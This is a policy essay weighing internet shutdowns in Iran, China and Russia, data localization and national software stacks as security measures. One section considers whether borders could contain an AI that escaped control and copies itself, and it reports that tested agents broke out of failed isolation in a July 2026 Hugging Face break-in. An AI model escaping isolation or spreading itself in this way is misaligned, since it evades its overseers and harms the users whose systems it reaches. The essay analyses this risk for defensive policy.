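Internet scans detected two nationwide shutdowns in Iran, from 8 to 25 January and from 1 March to 26 May. Others date the second from 28 February, when American and Israeli strikes began, and the scans detected a partial cut that day. Before the shutdowns, about 935,000 Iranian machines answered scans. The number fell by 98% in January. In late March and early April it was 10,000 to 11,000, about 1% of normal, and on the worst day only about 3,700 machines were really responding.

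Meanwhile, in 2026 Iran kept announcing 80 to 88% of its address blocks, which is normal because it always keeps some in reserve. In 2019, the share had dropped from 85% to 55%. But in 2026, about 97% of the blocks did not respond to test connections from any of the five cities. On 26 May, roughly 430 of them changed state everywhere within the same 18-hour window, which suggests one central decision.

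These numbers are the best evidence that a shutdown can protect a country. Attackers abroad can try to break into any machine that answers their scans, so the part of Iran's attack surface they could reach directly shrank by about 99%. An AI agent searching the world for unpatched servers would have found very little in Iran.

But the 1% of machines that stayed reachable through the gateway included the core systems of a mobile operator, the state's backbone network, the gateway company's own equipment and some machines that hosting companies kept visible. A spy or saboteur would probably choose these targets over a household's router. The shutdown may therefore have protected the least important machines best, although the measurements don't show whether any of the machines still reachable had flaws that an attacker could use.

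Some networks that appeared to stay online during the shutdown had never been behind the national gateway. Nearly all routes to ArvanCloud, an Iranian cloud company, ran through its sites abroad, so the government could not block them by dropping packets inside Iran. Any country that tries to control traffic at its border faces this problem, because companies place copies of their services wherever their customers are.

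Scans can also overstate a country's exposure to hackers after a shutdown. After each shutdown in Iran ended, the number of the country's machines on Censys rose to about 3.6 times the normal level, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the increase to fake replies. A device at the gateway was sending identical replies to one type of query on behalf of millions of addresses, including some that cannot belong to any machine.

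### What got in

Iran shut down its internet in June 2025, a day after the bank attacks it cited as justification. The pro-Israel group Predatory Sparrow claimed the attack on Bank Sepah, one of the country's largest state banks, according to L'Orient Today. An engineer at the banks' software supplier later wrote on LinkedIn that the attack had destroyed data at Sepah and a second bank, Pasargad, according to Iran International's *Wartime cyberattack wiped data from two major Iranian banks, expert says*. "We tried the backup site—same story there," the engineer wrote. The shutdown came too late to prevent this and could at most have stopped a second wave.

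The order of events in 2026 is more useful, because the country was cut off for long enough to compare periods.

| Date | Target | Iran's foreign connection | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2025 | A telecom operator | Open | A minister said defenders had repelled a complex attack |
| 18 January 2026 | State television | Cut | Hackers aired opposition messages for about ten minutes |
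| 28 February | A prayer app and news sites | Cut about four hours after air strikes began | Users received anti-government messages |
| 10 March | Bank Sepah and Bank Melli | Cut | Services failed, and the banks gave no cause |
| 13 June | Four banks | Partly restored 18 days earlier | Officials confirmed a cyberattack |
| 23 June | Three of the same banks | Partly restored | Officials confirmed a cyberattack and suspended card services |

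The December case helps opponents of shutdowns. MEA Tech Watch's *Iran says repelled 'one of world's most complex' cyberattacks on national infrastructure* (2026) reports communications minister Sattar Hashemi's claim that defenders fully contained the attack. If that is true, Iran contained it with its internet border open. But governments like to announce such victories, and there is no independent evidence for this one.

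The television hijack during the January shutdown doesn't show that the gateway let an attack through, because the hackers apparently interfered with a satellite transmission, which no internet gateway can filter. The Record reports that the broadcast showed Reza Pahlavi, the exiled crown prince, and The New Arab reports that the broadcaster admitted its signal was momentarily disrupted in some areas.

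The February attack on the prayer app BadeSaba, which had more than five million downloads, coincided with the first air strikes, according to CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?*. In *Iran's other front*, Sara Bazoobandi writes that internet traffic collapsed about four hours after the strikes began, so the hackers had probably finished before the shutdown. A government can't use a shutdown to stop a surprise attack unless it is willing to keep the country offline beforehand.

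The June 2026 attacks on Iranian banks are the best evidence that national restrictions help prevent attacks. Filterwatch's *From Partial Internet Restoration to Tighter Control Over Data Centers* (2026) reports that supporters of tighter restrictions in Iran said reconnecting to the world had exposed the banks. The dates are consistent with that claim, since the first attack came on 13 June, 18 days after the government began restoring access. Filterwatch's date is supported by Xinhua's *"Limited" cyberattack disrupts 4 Iranian banks' services, no data leakage reported* (2026), which relays an Iranian official, and by Iran Daily's *Cyberattack-hit services at four Iranian banks being restored*. NIAC's *Iran's Banking Sector Under Sustained Cyber Pressure* gives 14 June, the day officials confirmed the attack. Dawn's *Iran says card-based banking hit by cyberattack on three lenders* (2026)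 reported a second attack ten days after the first.

Hashemi's ministry denied that reconnection was to blame. Reconnection was also only partial. International traffic peaked in early June at around 60% of its earlier level, and data centres had still not regained their former access to the global internet. Nobody has published a technical report on how the attackers got in, so they may have come through the reopened gateway or an insider, or entered months earlier.

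Chance is another possible explanation. Iran was connected for about 260 days between 17 June 2025 and 23 June 2026, and officials or banks confirmed three rounds of attacks on banks in that period, all while the country was connected. That is about one round every 87 connected days. If attacks arrive at random at this rate and shutdowns have no effect on them, an 86-day shutdown would still have about a 37% chance of passing without a confirmed attack. The enemy presumably had stronger reasons than usual to attack in March, which makes a lack of attacks then less likely to be chance. But the failures on 10 March may have been an attack.

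Some of the harm in June came from defensive measures. Iran Daily reported that steps to protect the banks' shared systems had interrupted services, and on 23 June the state-owned company that runs those systems suspended all card operations at three banks. NIAC, an Iranian-American organisation, blames Iran's dependence on a few central providers, which lets one failure reach many banks. Separate systems for each bank might have reduced that dependence, but a national firewall would not have.

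### War, insiders and silence

Military strikes can cause the same outages as cyberattacks. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that services at Bank Sepah and Bank Melli failed from about 2 a.m. on 10 March, ten days into the shutdown. A missile destroyed Sepah's digital security centre early on 11 March, according to Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026). That was too late to have caused the initial failure, but other strikes or power cuts could have. The central bank, however, said both banks were working as usual.

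The same doubt applies to 28 February. The Jerusalem Post (2026) carried reports that Iran's isolated national network had failed under the combined offensive. If so, isolation did little to protect it. But the reports came on the first day of a war, partly from unnamed intelligence sources, and CSIS, an American think tank, notes that the strikes may also have cut fibre-optic cables.

Insiders can get around any national firewall or shutdown. Iran International reported that an Iranian news site had blamed Bank Sepah's slow recovery in 2025 on a "physical malware intrusion". The phrase is vague, but it suggests that someone brought the malware into the building. Attackers may also have got in through smuggled equipment that Payande and Charkameh suspect contains back doors.

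Underreporting does more than any other confounder to make shutdowns look effective. When a country is offline, foreign researchers can't see inside its networks, and victims can't post about what happened to them. The best account of the 2025 bank attack was an engineer's LinkedIn post, and few Iranian engineers could have published one in April 2026. CSIS also warns that outsiders struggle to tell whether a service failed because of hackers or because the government switched something off. Reports of attacks should therefore fall during a shutdown even if the number of attacks stays the same.

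Analysts disagree about whether the shutdowns worked, partly because they have different goals in mind. CSIS thought the blackout could make further intrusions and propaganda from abroad less effective, while Bazoobandi argues that it did not limit the military capabilities of Iran's adversaries "in any meaningful way". Neither based this on a count of attacks. Both could be right, since a blackout could stop hackers from defacing a website but do nothing about an air strike.

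The shutdown did not reliably protect other countries from Iran either. American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat* reports that Unit 42, the research team of security company Palo Alto Networks, expected the blackout to make it harder for state-aligned hackers to coordinate. But Iran's leaders and other officials kept their access, The National (2026) reported, and many of Iran's allies work from abroad. *'There are a lot more attacks happening that aren't being reported'* (Klepper, 2026) describes Israelis who, as they fled an Iranian missile strike, received a text offering information on bomb shelters, with a link that installed spyware on their phones.

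The cost of Iran's shutdown is easier to estimate than its benefit. A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct loss at $30–40 million a day, with indirect losses probably twice as large, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Over 86 days, the direct loss alone comes to between $2.6 billion and $3.4 billion. To pay for itself as a security measure, the shutdown would have had to prevent at least that much damage from attacks. That is possible, since one very destructive attack on the payment system might cost billions, but there is no sign that Iranian officials have tried to show that it did.

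### China's filter as a target

China's national firewall is older and far more sophisticated than Iran's, but it was built mainly to stop people in China from reaching banned sites. It lets most other traffic through, including most connections from abroad to Chinese servers. Chinese officials say foreign hackers have got through it. In October 2025 the security ministry accused the US National Security Agency of a long campaign against the centre that keeps China's standard time. The ministry said the campaign began with the theft of data from staff members' phones. The accusation comes from a rival government and is hard to check, but if it is accurate, the firewall did not prevent one of the most serious kinds of attack.

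The firewall also created a weakness of its own, in the part that sends false answers when people look up banned domain names. Shencha Fan and colleagues described it in *Wallbleed* (2025), named after Heartbleed, a famous flaw in encryption software.

A query for a domain name gives the length of each part of the name before the part itself. The firewall's equipment did not check these lengths against the size of the query. If someone sent a query with a length that ran past its end, the equipment kept reading and copied whatever came next in its memory into the false answer. Each answer could leak up to 125 bytes, often fragments of other people's internet traffic that the equipment had just handled. Some contained passwords or the cookies that keep users logged in.

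Attackers outside China could also exploit the flaw, because the equipment answered queries from abroad. The researchers studied it from October 2021 and saw the operators patch it partially in November 2023 and completely in March 2024. So for at least two years, a system that the government justified partly on security grounds let strangers read pieces of Chinese users' traffic.

A filter that inspects a whole country's traffic runs everyone's packets through complicated software, so one mistake, such as a memory error, can expose everyone at once. Without the filter, an attacker who wanted the same data would have to break into many separate networks. The risk has probably grown, since AI is good at finding memory errors. In September 2025, more than 500 gigabytes of source code and internal documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a company with ties to the creators of China's Great Firewall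 that has sold filtering systems to other governments. Anyone can now search that code for flaws.

Wallbleed means that a fair estimate of a firewall's benefits has to subtract the attacks the firewall makes possible. It does not show that the firewall did more harm than good. The researchers did not report that criminals had used the flaw, and a government could reply that it eventually fixed the flaw.

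### Russia's 2019 law in practice

Russia could not simply copy Iran, because Russian networks have many connections to foreign ones. The 2019 law instead required internet providers to install filtering boxes that the state supplies and the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, controls remotely. The boxes sit inside many companies' networks rather than at one gateway.

Russia's internet regulator has used its filters mostly against websites. In March 2021 it slowed down Twitter by filtering for the text "t.co", Twitter's short address. That text also appears in "microsoft.com" and "reddit.com", so those sites slowed down too. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the regulator blocked Facebook and Instagram. Since May 2025 authorities have repeatedly cut mobile internet in many regions, saying that Ukrainian drones use the network, and they have drawn up an allowlist of services that keep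 working.

Hackers have broken into some of Russia's best-known organisations. In May 2022 an attack took the video site Rutube offline for days. In October 2024 another disrupted the state broadcaster VGTRK, and the Kremlin called it unprecedented. In July 2025 the airline Aeroflot cancelled dozens of flights after an attack that prosecutors confirmed. Two groups, one from Belarus, said they had been inside its network for a year and had destroyed thousands of servers. They may have exaggerated, but if they were inside for that long, the state's filtering equipment failed to detect them or cut them off.

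These cases weigh against the claim that the law improves security, with two reservations. Russia has been at war since 2022 and would have attracted more hackers under any law, so its breaches don't show that the law made things worse. The filtering boxes may also help against floods of junk traffic, the kind of attack a national border would most plausibly help stop. Several Russian government websites began blocking foreign visitors after such floods in 2022, but individual websites can do that without a national system.

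Russia's experience is a better guide than Iran's to what a permanent internet border would achieve. A modern economy can't keep 99% of its machines hidden from the world, so any government that wants trade and software updates must let most traffic through, as Russia does. The traffic of an attacker trying to break into an airline can then blend in with that of the airline's customers.

### Could a border contain AI that spreads by itself?

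A national firewall or shutdown might also help prevent AI disasters other than cyberattacks, if it could keep out an AI system that had escaped human control and was copying itself from machine to machine.

The WannaCry worm suggests that filtering can help when it is set up in advance against the right traffic. WannaCry spread around the world in a day in May 2017 by connecting to Windows computers through one network port, a numbered entry point. China's firewall did not keep it out, and it hit universities, police offices and petrol stations. But some Chinese telecom companies had blocked that port after earlier worms, while the universities' network had not, which is one reason universities suffered so badly.

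WannaCry also shows how isolation can backfire. Before locking a computer's files, the program tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. A researcher in Britain registered the address, which halted most of the outbreak. Computers that couldn't reach the address were still at risk, so a country that had cut its connections that afternoon would have lost this protection.

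A shutdown also has to come early. In an example with invented numbers, a program starts on one machine and doubles the number it controls every hour, and a country has 1% of the world's vulnerable machines. In less than seven hours, the program controls about 100 machines, one of which is probably in that country. Iran, which has a central gateway and plenty of practice, needed more than two hours to stop its traffic on 8 January. An equally prepared government would have about four and a half hours to notice a new program on fewer than 100 machines worldwide, understand it and order the shutdown. Keeping the program inside the country where it started would be even harder, because most of its first targets would be abroad.

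AI agents are easier for defenders to cut off than worms, because a worm carries everything it needs, while an agent depends on a large model, which usually runs in a data centre. Many attackers in 2026 used commercial models on their makers' servers. If a country closed its gateway, an agent whose model ran abroad would lose contact with the computers it had compromised inside the country, and could do nothing new there until the connection returned. This is probably the best argument for having an emergency switch against AI attacks.

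The advantage shrinks if the agent can run a model locally. Open-weight models are already on computers in most countries, so the agent wouldn't need to carry one across the border. It would still need powerful hardware, which is rarer than ordinary servers and easier to watch, so a government worried about rogue AI might gain more by monitoring its own data centres than by filtering foreign traffic.

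In the best-known loss of control so far, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents it was testing, but the isolation failed. Both companies are American and the break-in did not involve a national border, so a filter on traffic entering or leaving the United States would not have stopped it. Better isolation of the test would have protected Hugging Face's users in every country.

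If an AI system had already spread worldwide, governments could consider shutting down the internet everywhere. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined this in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), along with two other last resorts. One was to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, where the electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics over a large area. The other was to release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue system or use up the computing power it needed. Vermeer found that existing tools are unlikely to be effective against such an AI.

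The Iranian shutdowns help explain why a global one would be so difficult. Iran could disconnect in two hours because one state company carries most of its foreign traffic. No one can order all the world's networks to disconnect. Governments would have to agree within hours, and any country that stayed connected would give the AI somewhere to keep working. Cutting the links would also leave every copy of the AI running on its own machine, and people would have to find those copies without the internet to coordinate the search. Stopping the copies from communicating could still be valuable if they depended on one another, or if it gave engineers time to switch off data centres by hand. Dubber and Lazar's advice that water and power companies should be able to work without a network matters even more here, because the shutdown would take the network away.

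### Evidence that would settle the matter

Iran's allowlist created something close to an experiment, because it left some organisations connected to the world while cutting off similar ones. If incident records showed that connected banks or ministries suffered several times as many break-ins as disconnected ones of the same size, that would be good evidence that shutdowns reduce attacks. Investigators would have to allow for the connected organisations being more important, and so more attractive to attackers. Only the Iranian government could open those records, and it hasn't even published a report on the June bank attacks.

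Researchers elsewhere could do something similar without a government's help. They could place identical decoy servers in countries with strict internet borders and in countries with open ones, then record how many attacks reach each server and how many come from domestic addresses. If decoys behind a firewall received far fewer attacks, the firewall would be stopping at least the automated ones. If they received about as many, mostly from domestic addresses, attackers would be getting around it with rented or hijacked machines inside the country. Researchers could also compare neighbouring Russian regions, where mobile shutdowns happen on different days.

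Decoys would provide little evidence about patient intruders like those who claimed to have spent a year inside Aeroflot. The most useful evidence about such intruders would be a public account of how each serious attack began, whether through a foreign connection, a stolen password, a supplier or an employee. If most began with a direct connection from abroad, a national firewall could have stopped them.

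## Does storing data at home make it safer?

A national firewall tries to keep attackers from reaching a country's computers, while data localization leaves the computers reachable and governs only where data is stored. Storing data at home does little to stop a hacker with an administrator's stolen password, who doesn't need to know which country the disk is in. It helps much more against foreign courts that demand data and foreign police or soldiers who seize the machines holding it. These are all security threats, and where a hospital keeps its records has little to do with preventing disasters caused by AI.

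### Copies, confinement and foreign access

"Data localization" covers rules of varying strictness. The mildest require companies to keep a copy in the country but let them send the data abroad too. Hard localization forbids sending it abroad, as India does with some financial data. The strictest also try to stop foreigners from reaching data kept in the country. To earn France's SecNumCloud, a security certificate for cloud services, providers must store data in the European Union, use support staff there and accept strict limits on foreign ownership.

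| Threat | Copy at home | Data only at home | Foreign access barred as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign court orders a company to hand over data | No help | Helps only if the company is beyond the court's reach | Helps |
| Foreign authorities seize machines in their country | The data survives, but they can read it | Helps | Helps |
| A hacker breaks in remotely | No help | No help | Little help |
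| Fire or war destroys data centres at home | A foreign copy may survive | Every copy is at risk | Every copy is at risk |

Keeping data in the country doesn't by itself stop foreign legal demands, because American law can require an American company to hand over data stored on a server in Paris. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026) notes that Canada's government has warned about this, and that the French certificate aims to protect data against foreign laws as well as criminals. Barring foreign staff removes some accounts that a hacker could steal, but the provider then has to give the same powers to someone in the country.

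### What defenders lose

In *The Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization* (2025), Peter Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo of the Georgia Institute of Technology make the fullest case that localization weakens security. They examined the 2013 edition of ISO 27002, an international standard for managing security, which groups defensive measures under 14 headings, such as access control and incident management. For each heading, they asked what would happen if a company could not send personal data out of a country. They found obstacles under 13 of the 14. The exception was physical security, such as locks and fences, which is local anyway.

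The count is so high partly because personal data under European law can include usernames, device numbers and IP addresses, which fill the logs that security teams read. Suppose a thief steals the password of an employee in Munich and uses it in the company's Mumbai office while the employee is still logged in at home. A team that sees both offices' logs can tell that something is wrong. If the EU and India both forbid exporting such logs, nobody can legally combine them. If only one did, the company could move its security team to that country and send everyone else's logs there.

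Localization can also cut organizations off from outside help. In 2021 Portugal's data protection authority ordered a government agency to stop using Cloudflare's security services. Even a large security firm may have its best experts in one or two countries, and a strict localization rule would stop them from examining a client's data remotely.

In a companion paper, *Risks to Cybersecurity from Data Localization, Organized by Techniques, Tactics, and Procedures*, Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and colleagues (2023) used ATT&CK, a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE that sorts intruders' behaviour into 14 tactics, from scouting a target to damaging it. They judged that losing access to personal data would hamper defence against every tactic except execution, the running of malicious code. They also expect problems for penetration tests, in which a company hires friendly hackers to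 break in. A criminal can use account details stolen from a network in one country to break into a network in another, but a hired tester isn't allowed to.

Neither count measures how much security a country would lose, because each gives a small inconvenience the same weight as a serious one. One obstacle under staff management, for example, is that a foreign manager could not see who had finished security training. The ATT&CK exercise was also based on defenders losing personal data altogether, whereas localization still lets them use it inside the country. Its count is therefore a better measure of how much defenders rely on personal data than of what a localization law would do. Microsoft helped fund both papers, and three of the second paper's authors worked for the security company CrowdStrike, whose services depend on pooled data. Both papers analyse rules and practices, and neither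 counts actual breaches.

The companion paper estimates how much localization could delay the detection of an attack. Suppose an attacker works through 100 million addresses, trying one a minute to avoid notice. A security company guards 100,000 of them and raises an alarm when the attacker first touches one. The chance that the attacker has missed every guarded machine after *n* tries is about 0.999 to the power *n*, so the chance of an alarm reaches 80% after about 1,600 tries, or 27 hours. If localization splits the company's customers into two equal groups that can't share data, each group needs about twice as long to reach the same chance. The paper gives 55 hours, although its formula gives about 54.

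The model's result depends on no warning crossing the border. The first guarded machine that the attacker touches must be in one group or the other, so that group raises the alarm as early as the undivided network would have, and the other loses time only if it isn't warned. A warning can describe the flaw under attack without including personal data, although the attacker's IP address may count as personal data. Swire and colleagues knew of no general ban on data transfers that made an exception for detecting criminal attacks. Columbia SIPA (2023), a student report for the security company Palo Alto Networks that covers 12 countries and the EU, treats the harm to defenders as an unintended consequence of policies that mainly aim to protect privacy.

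Pooled monitoring is most useful against slow attackers. If an attacker made 2,900 login attempts a minute, the rate of the attempts that Microsoft attributed to a swarm of AI agents, either group would probably be alerted in little more than a minute. Pooling would become more valuable if AI agents learned to be stealthy, as Britain's cyber agency has warned they might. Defenders also train AI to recognise attacks, and localization would leave them with less data to train it on.

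### A war and a fire

Ukraine changed its data localization rules just as its data centres came under threat. A localization requirement from December 2021 was still in force in mid-January 2022, according to Baker McKenzie (2022), although parliament had already passed a law to fix it. Parliament adopted a law on cloud services about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February. The clearest permission to move public registers abroad came in March. The Verkhovna Rada's *Ukraine strengthens its cybersecurity under the martial law* (2022), a notice parliament published on 18 March, says that state bodies will be able to keep the registers on foreign cloud servers. BRDO's *Ukraine strengthens cyber defense* (2022), from the policy organisation whose experts drafted the law, adds that backups could go abroad too.

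One of Russia's early missile strikes hit a Ukrainian government data centre, but Ukraine still restricted where its data could be stored. Cloud providers may not put equipment in Russia or in occupied territory, according to Chambers' *The National Bank of Ukraine to regulate the use of cloud technologies*. Odessa Journal quotes an official who said that Ukraine could use clouds in NATO countries but would keep its register of conscripts at home. In February 2025, the government decided that state registers could stay abroad after the war, according to dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*.

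Storing backups abroad may not protect them from hackers. On 19 December 2024, an attack disabled registers that Ukraine's justice ministry runs, and notaries had to work without them. The hackers said they had also destroyed backup copies on servers in Poland, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine recovers key notarial registers affected by Russian cyberattack* (2024). The ministry restored the registers in January, and The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack* reports that Russian military intelligence was the suspect. Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact* quotes the minister as saying no data had been lost.

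The hackers may have lied about Poland, or other copies may have survived. Either way, storing a backup in Poland protects it from a missile aimed at Kyiv but not from someone with the right stolen account. To protect a backup from hackers, its owner has to disconnect it or make sure that no ordinary administrator can delete it, and the country where it's stored matters much less.

South Korea lost government data to a fire, not to hackers or a foreign government. The fire broke out on 26 September 2025 at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a state data centre that housed 647 government systems, according to Lee (2025), in *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*. It destroyed 96 of them, and staff shut down the other 551 to protect them from the heat. Of the 96, only G-Drive, where officials kept their working files, had no backed-up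 data, BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* reports.

The fire destroyed about 858 terabytes of those files. About 125,000 officials used the drive, and the personnel ministry had kept all its work there, according to The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery*. An interior ministry official told the newspaper that final reports should have survived in a separate system for approving documents.

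The rest of the data mostly survived, but recovery was slow. None of the 96 destroyed systems had standby servers ready to take over, according to figures from a lawmaker's office reported in The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. Full recovery took 95 days, and parliament approved 343.4 billion won to improve recovery systems and gradually move the ageing centre, according to the same newspaper's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days*.

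South Korea could have saved G-Drive by keeping a copy in another Korean city, without using a foreign cloud. The agency already made remote backups of 352 systems, mainly at its centre in Gongju. It had not copied G-Drive outside the building because the storage was too large and slow, The Asia Business Daily reported. Data is safer with a second copy somewhere else, which localization makes harder for some countries than for others. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo point out that a small market may not support even one world-class data centre. A small country that forbids foreign backups could easily end up with all its data in one building, and in a war even several buildings may not be enough.

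### Where European data sits

Legal limits on where data is stored can't protect it if companies ignore them. European privacy law allows companies to keep some personal data outside the EU, but it restricts transfers to countries whose protections the European Commission has not approved. In *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU*, Gamero-Garrido, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked where the servers behind popular European websites were located.

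In August 2022 the researchers loaded popular sites in 19 EU countries through household internet connections and recorded the other servers that each page contacted. They looked up each server's likely location in a database, then tested it by timing replies. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a server that answers a computer in Warsaw within ten milliseconds can't be in America. If a server still seemed to be in an unapproved country, they measured again from inside that country.

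On average, 2.3% of the servers that people in each EU country reached were in countries the EU had not approved for data transfers, as were 1.4% of known trackers, which follow people from site to site. Poland had the highest share of such servers, at 4.6%. The United States, Turkey and Russia accounted for most cases. The US counted as unapproved because the EU did not approve its current transfer arrangement until 2023, so the same measurements would probably give a lower figure today.

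These results show that most of the data went first to servers in permitted places. They don't show where it went next, because a server in Frankfurt can send a copy to Virginia without the visitor's browser contacting Virginia. They also don't show that the law worked, because companies put servers near their customers to make pages load faster, and Gamero-Garrido and colleagues could not separate that motive from compliance. Their method misses some servers too, identifying 170 of 200 cases in a test with machines they knew to be in the US.

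Storing data at home also doesn't guarantee that a domestic company runs the servers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and found that, by investment value, foreign companies operated about 53% of them, domestic companies operated 11%, and the operators of the remaining 36% were unknown. A government that builds data centres at home to escape foreign legal demands may therefore find that their operators are still subject to those demands.

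### What breach counts leave out

Supporters of localization argue, with good reason, that counting breaches is the wrong way to measure safety. When a foreign court orders a cloud company to hand over a ministry's files, no breach register records it, because nobody has broken in. The court may also forbid the company to tell its customer. A country could suffer as many hacks as before and still be safer, because foreign governments can read less of its data. This argument supports rules that bar foreign control, like the French certificate, much more than rules that only require a copy of the data at home.

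Localization can also help investigators. Italy considered strict local requirements for important organisations' security services, partly so that officials could inspect the equipment in person after an incident, but it later dropped the requirements.

The harm to defenders might be avoidable, too. Swire and Kennedy-Mayo suggest exceptions that would let foreign experts see data when local staff can't solve a security problem, and a government could also exempt threat data. Defenders could also analyse encrypted data without seeing what it contains, although few organisations do this yet. A law with good exceptions would keep most of the protection against foreign courts while restricting security monitoring much less.

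However, governments can get some of that protection without localization. A government can encrypt its backups, store them abroad and keep the keys at home, so a foreign court can get only files it can't read. This works well for backups of registers, which nobody needs to read until the originals are gone, but badly for data that a foreign cloud has to process every day. Keeping data at home also makes it easier for the home government to seize, so it doesn't protect people who fear their own government more than a foreign one.

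### Testing the claim against breaches

The most direct evidence so far suggests that data localization doesn't prevent break-ins. William Akoto, Samantha Bradshaw and Trey Herr compared countries with and without localization laws and found no discernible reduction in the likelihood of breaches, according to American University's summary of their study, *Do data localization policies really improve cybersecurity outcomes?* (2026). This weakens the case governments make for localization as protection from hackers, but it doesn't confirm Swire and Kennedy-Mayo's fear that localization makes breaches worse, since the lack of a discernible benefit isn't evidence of harm.

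Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret. For example, *Banking system stability* (2025) used a University of Maryland database of cyberattacks to test laws against cybercrime, and found fewer and less costly incidents after countries adopted them. But a government that passes such a law may start spending more on security in the same year, which could explain the drop. Studies of localization would also have to treat rules requiring a copy at home separately from bans on exports, because the two should have different effects.

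Better evidence would come from companies that run the same software in many countries. When one country adopts hard localization, researchers could compare how quickly a company's branch there detects intruders with how quickly its other branches do, before and after the change. If Swire and his colleagues are right, detection in that branch should slow down. For each breach, researchers would also need to know how the attacker got in, where the data was, and whether the law stopped anyone from sharing a warning or calling in foreign help.

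European regulators already hold some of this information, because organisations must report serious breaches of personal data to them within 72 hours. But regulators publish only limited figures, and *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) notes that the differences in reported breaches between European countries remain unexplained. Testing the claim about foreign courts would require cloud companies to publish how many demands they receive from each government, where the data was stored, and how often they handed it over.

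## Are countries safer with their own software?

A sovereign stack replaces the programs a country shares with the rest of the world, whereas data localization only moves its data. Supporters want to escape foreign suppliers who could switch their products off, and many also expect a country with its own software to be spared when attackers find a flaw that cripples computers around the world. Security specialists have argued about this second benefit since 2003, though mostly with companies in mind. The argument is mainly about cyberattacks, but whether countries run different software also affects how far an AI system that had escaped human control could spread.

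### One crop, one disease

By the early 2000s nearly every personal computer ran Windows. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that this was as dangerous as planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. A worm that exploits a flaw in Windows can infect almost any computer it reaches without first identifying the type of machine. Each infected computer then attacks others, a process they called cascade failure.

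A second server protects a hospital against a disk failure in the first one, but not against a worm if both run the same software, because a worm that can enter one can enter the other. The spare would have to be a different kind of machine to survive.

A trade group that had long campaigned against Microsoft's monopoly published the report. Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after the report appeared, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

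Geer and colleagues wanted a rule that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry, and they wanted Microsoft to publish the details that rival programs need to work with its products. They didn't propose national software, which can easily break that rule. If a government replaces Windows with one domestic system in every ministry, the world's computers become more varied, but the ministries are as uniform as before, so an attacker interested only in that country still needs just one flaw.

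### Four stacks instead of one

A calculation with invented numbers shows what a country gains and loses. Suppose the whole world runs one software stack, and each year there is a 5% chance that attackers cripple it through a single flaw. If the world instead splits into four equal blocs with separate stacks, each has the same 5% risk, and failures are independent. The chance that all four fail in the same year is 0.05⁴, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁴. The last column assumes that each bloc has fewer experts to defend its own stack, which doubles the risk.

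| | One stack, 5% risk | Four stacks, 5% risk each | Four stacks, 10% risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the world hit per year | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that everyone is hit in the same year | 5% | 0.0006% | 0.01% |
| Chance that at least one bloc is hit | 5% | 18.5% | 34% |

Splitting the stack replaces a rare worldwide disaster with more frequent regional ones, without reducing the average harm. Each bloc still has a 5% risk of its stack failing, but when that happens, the other three can send help and keep trading.

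If defence gets thinner, the average harm doubles, so four weaker stacks are the better choice only if crippling all the blocs at once does more than twice the harm of crippling them one at a time. A failure that stopped payments, power and food deliveries everywhere might do that much harm, but a few days of cancelled flights probably wouldn't. A country that builds a weaker stack also bears the extra risk itself, while the whole world shares the benefit of a less likely global failure.

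Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later found the argument too simple. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) points out that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, antivirus programs and patches, so the 5% chance of losing everything at once is too pessimistic. Schneier also thinks that one system run by experts is much safer than two run by less skilled people, and that two systems give little more diversity than one.

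Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft made a similar point about cost in Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003). Airlines buy few types of aircraft because a uniform fleet costs less to maintain, even though a design fault could ground the whole fleet.

Popularity doesn't fully explain which products attackers hit. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) observed that the free web server Apache ran more sites than Microsoft's server but had not suffered comparable worms, and blamed the difference on Microsoft's shoddy code.

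Some diversity is possible without a second supplier. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble where programs sit in memory, so that an exploit written for one computer would often fail on the next. Geer told eWeek that this felt like "total vindication".

### The parts that all stacks share

The calculation assumes that the four stacks fail independently, but real national systems don't. Writing an operating system from scratch takes years, so most countries that want their own start with Linux, which anyone may copy and alter. FSTEC's *BDU:2024-04556* (2024), a record in the Russian state's vulnerability database, describes a Linux flaw that an attacker could use to crash a machine. It lists affected products from five Russian suppliers, including Astra Linux and RED OS, and each supplier had to distribute its own fix. FSTEC's *BDU:2025-12599* (2025) describes a flaw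 in cURL, a common tool for transferring data, that affected Astra Linux, RED OS and systems from the American company Red Hat.

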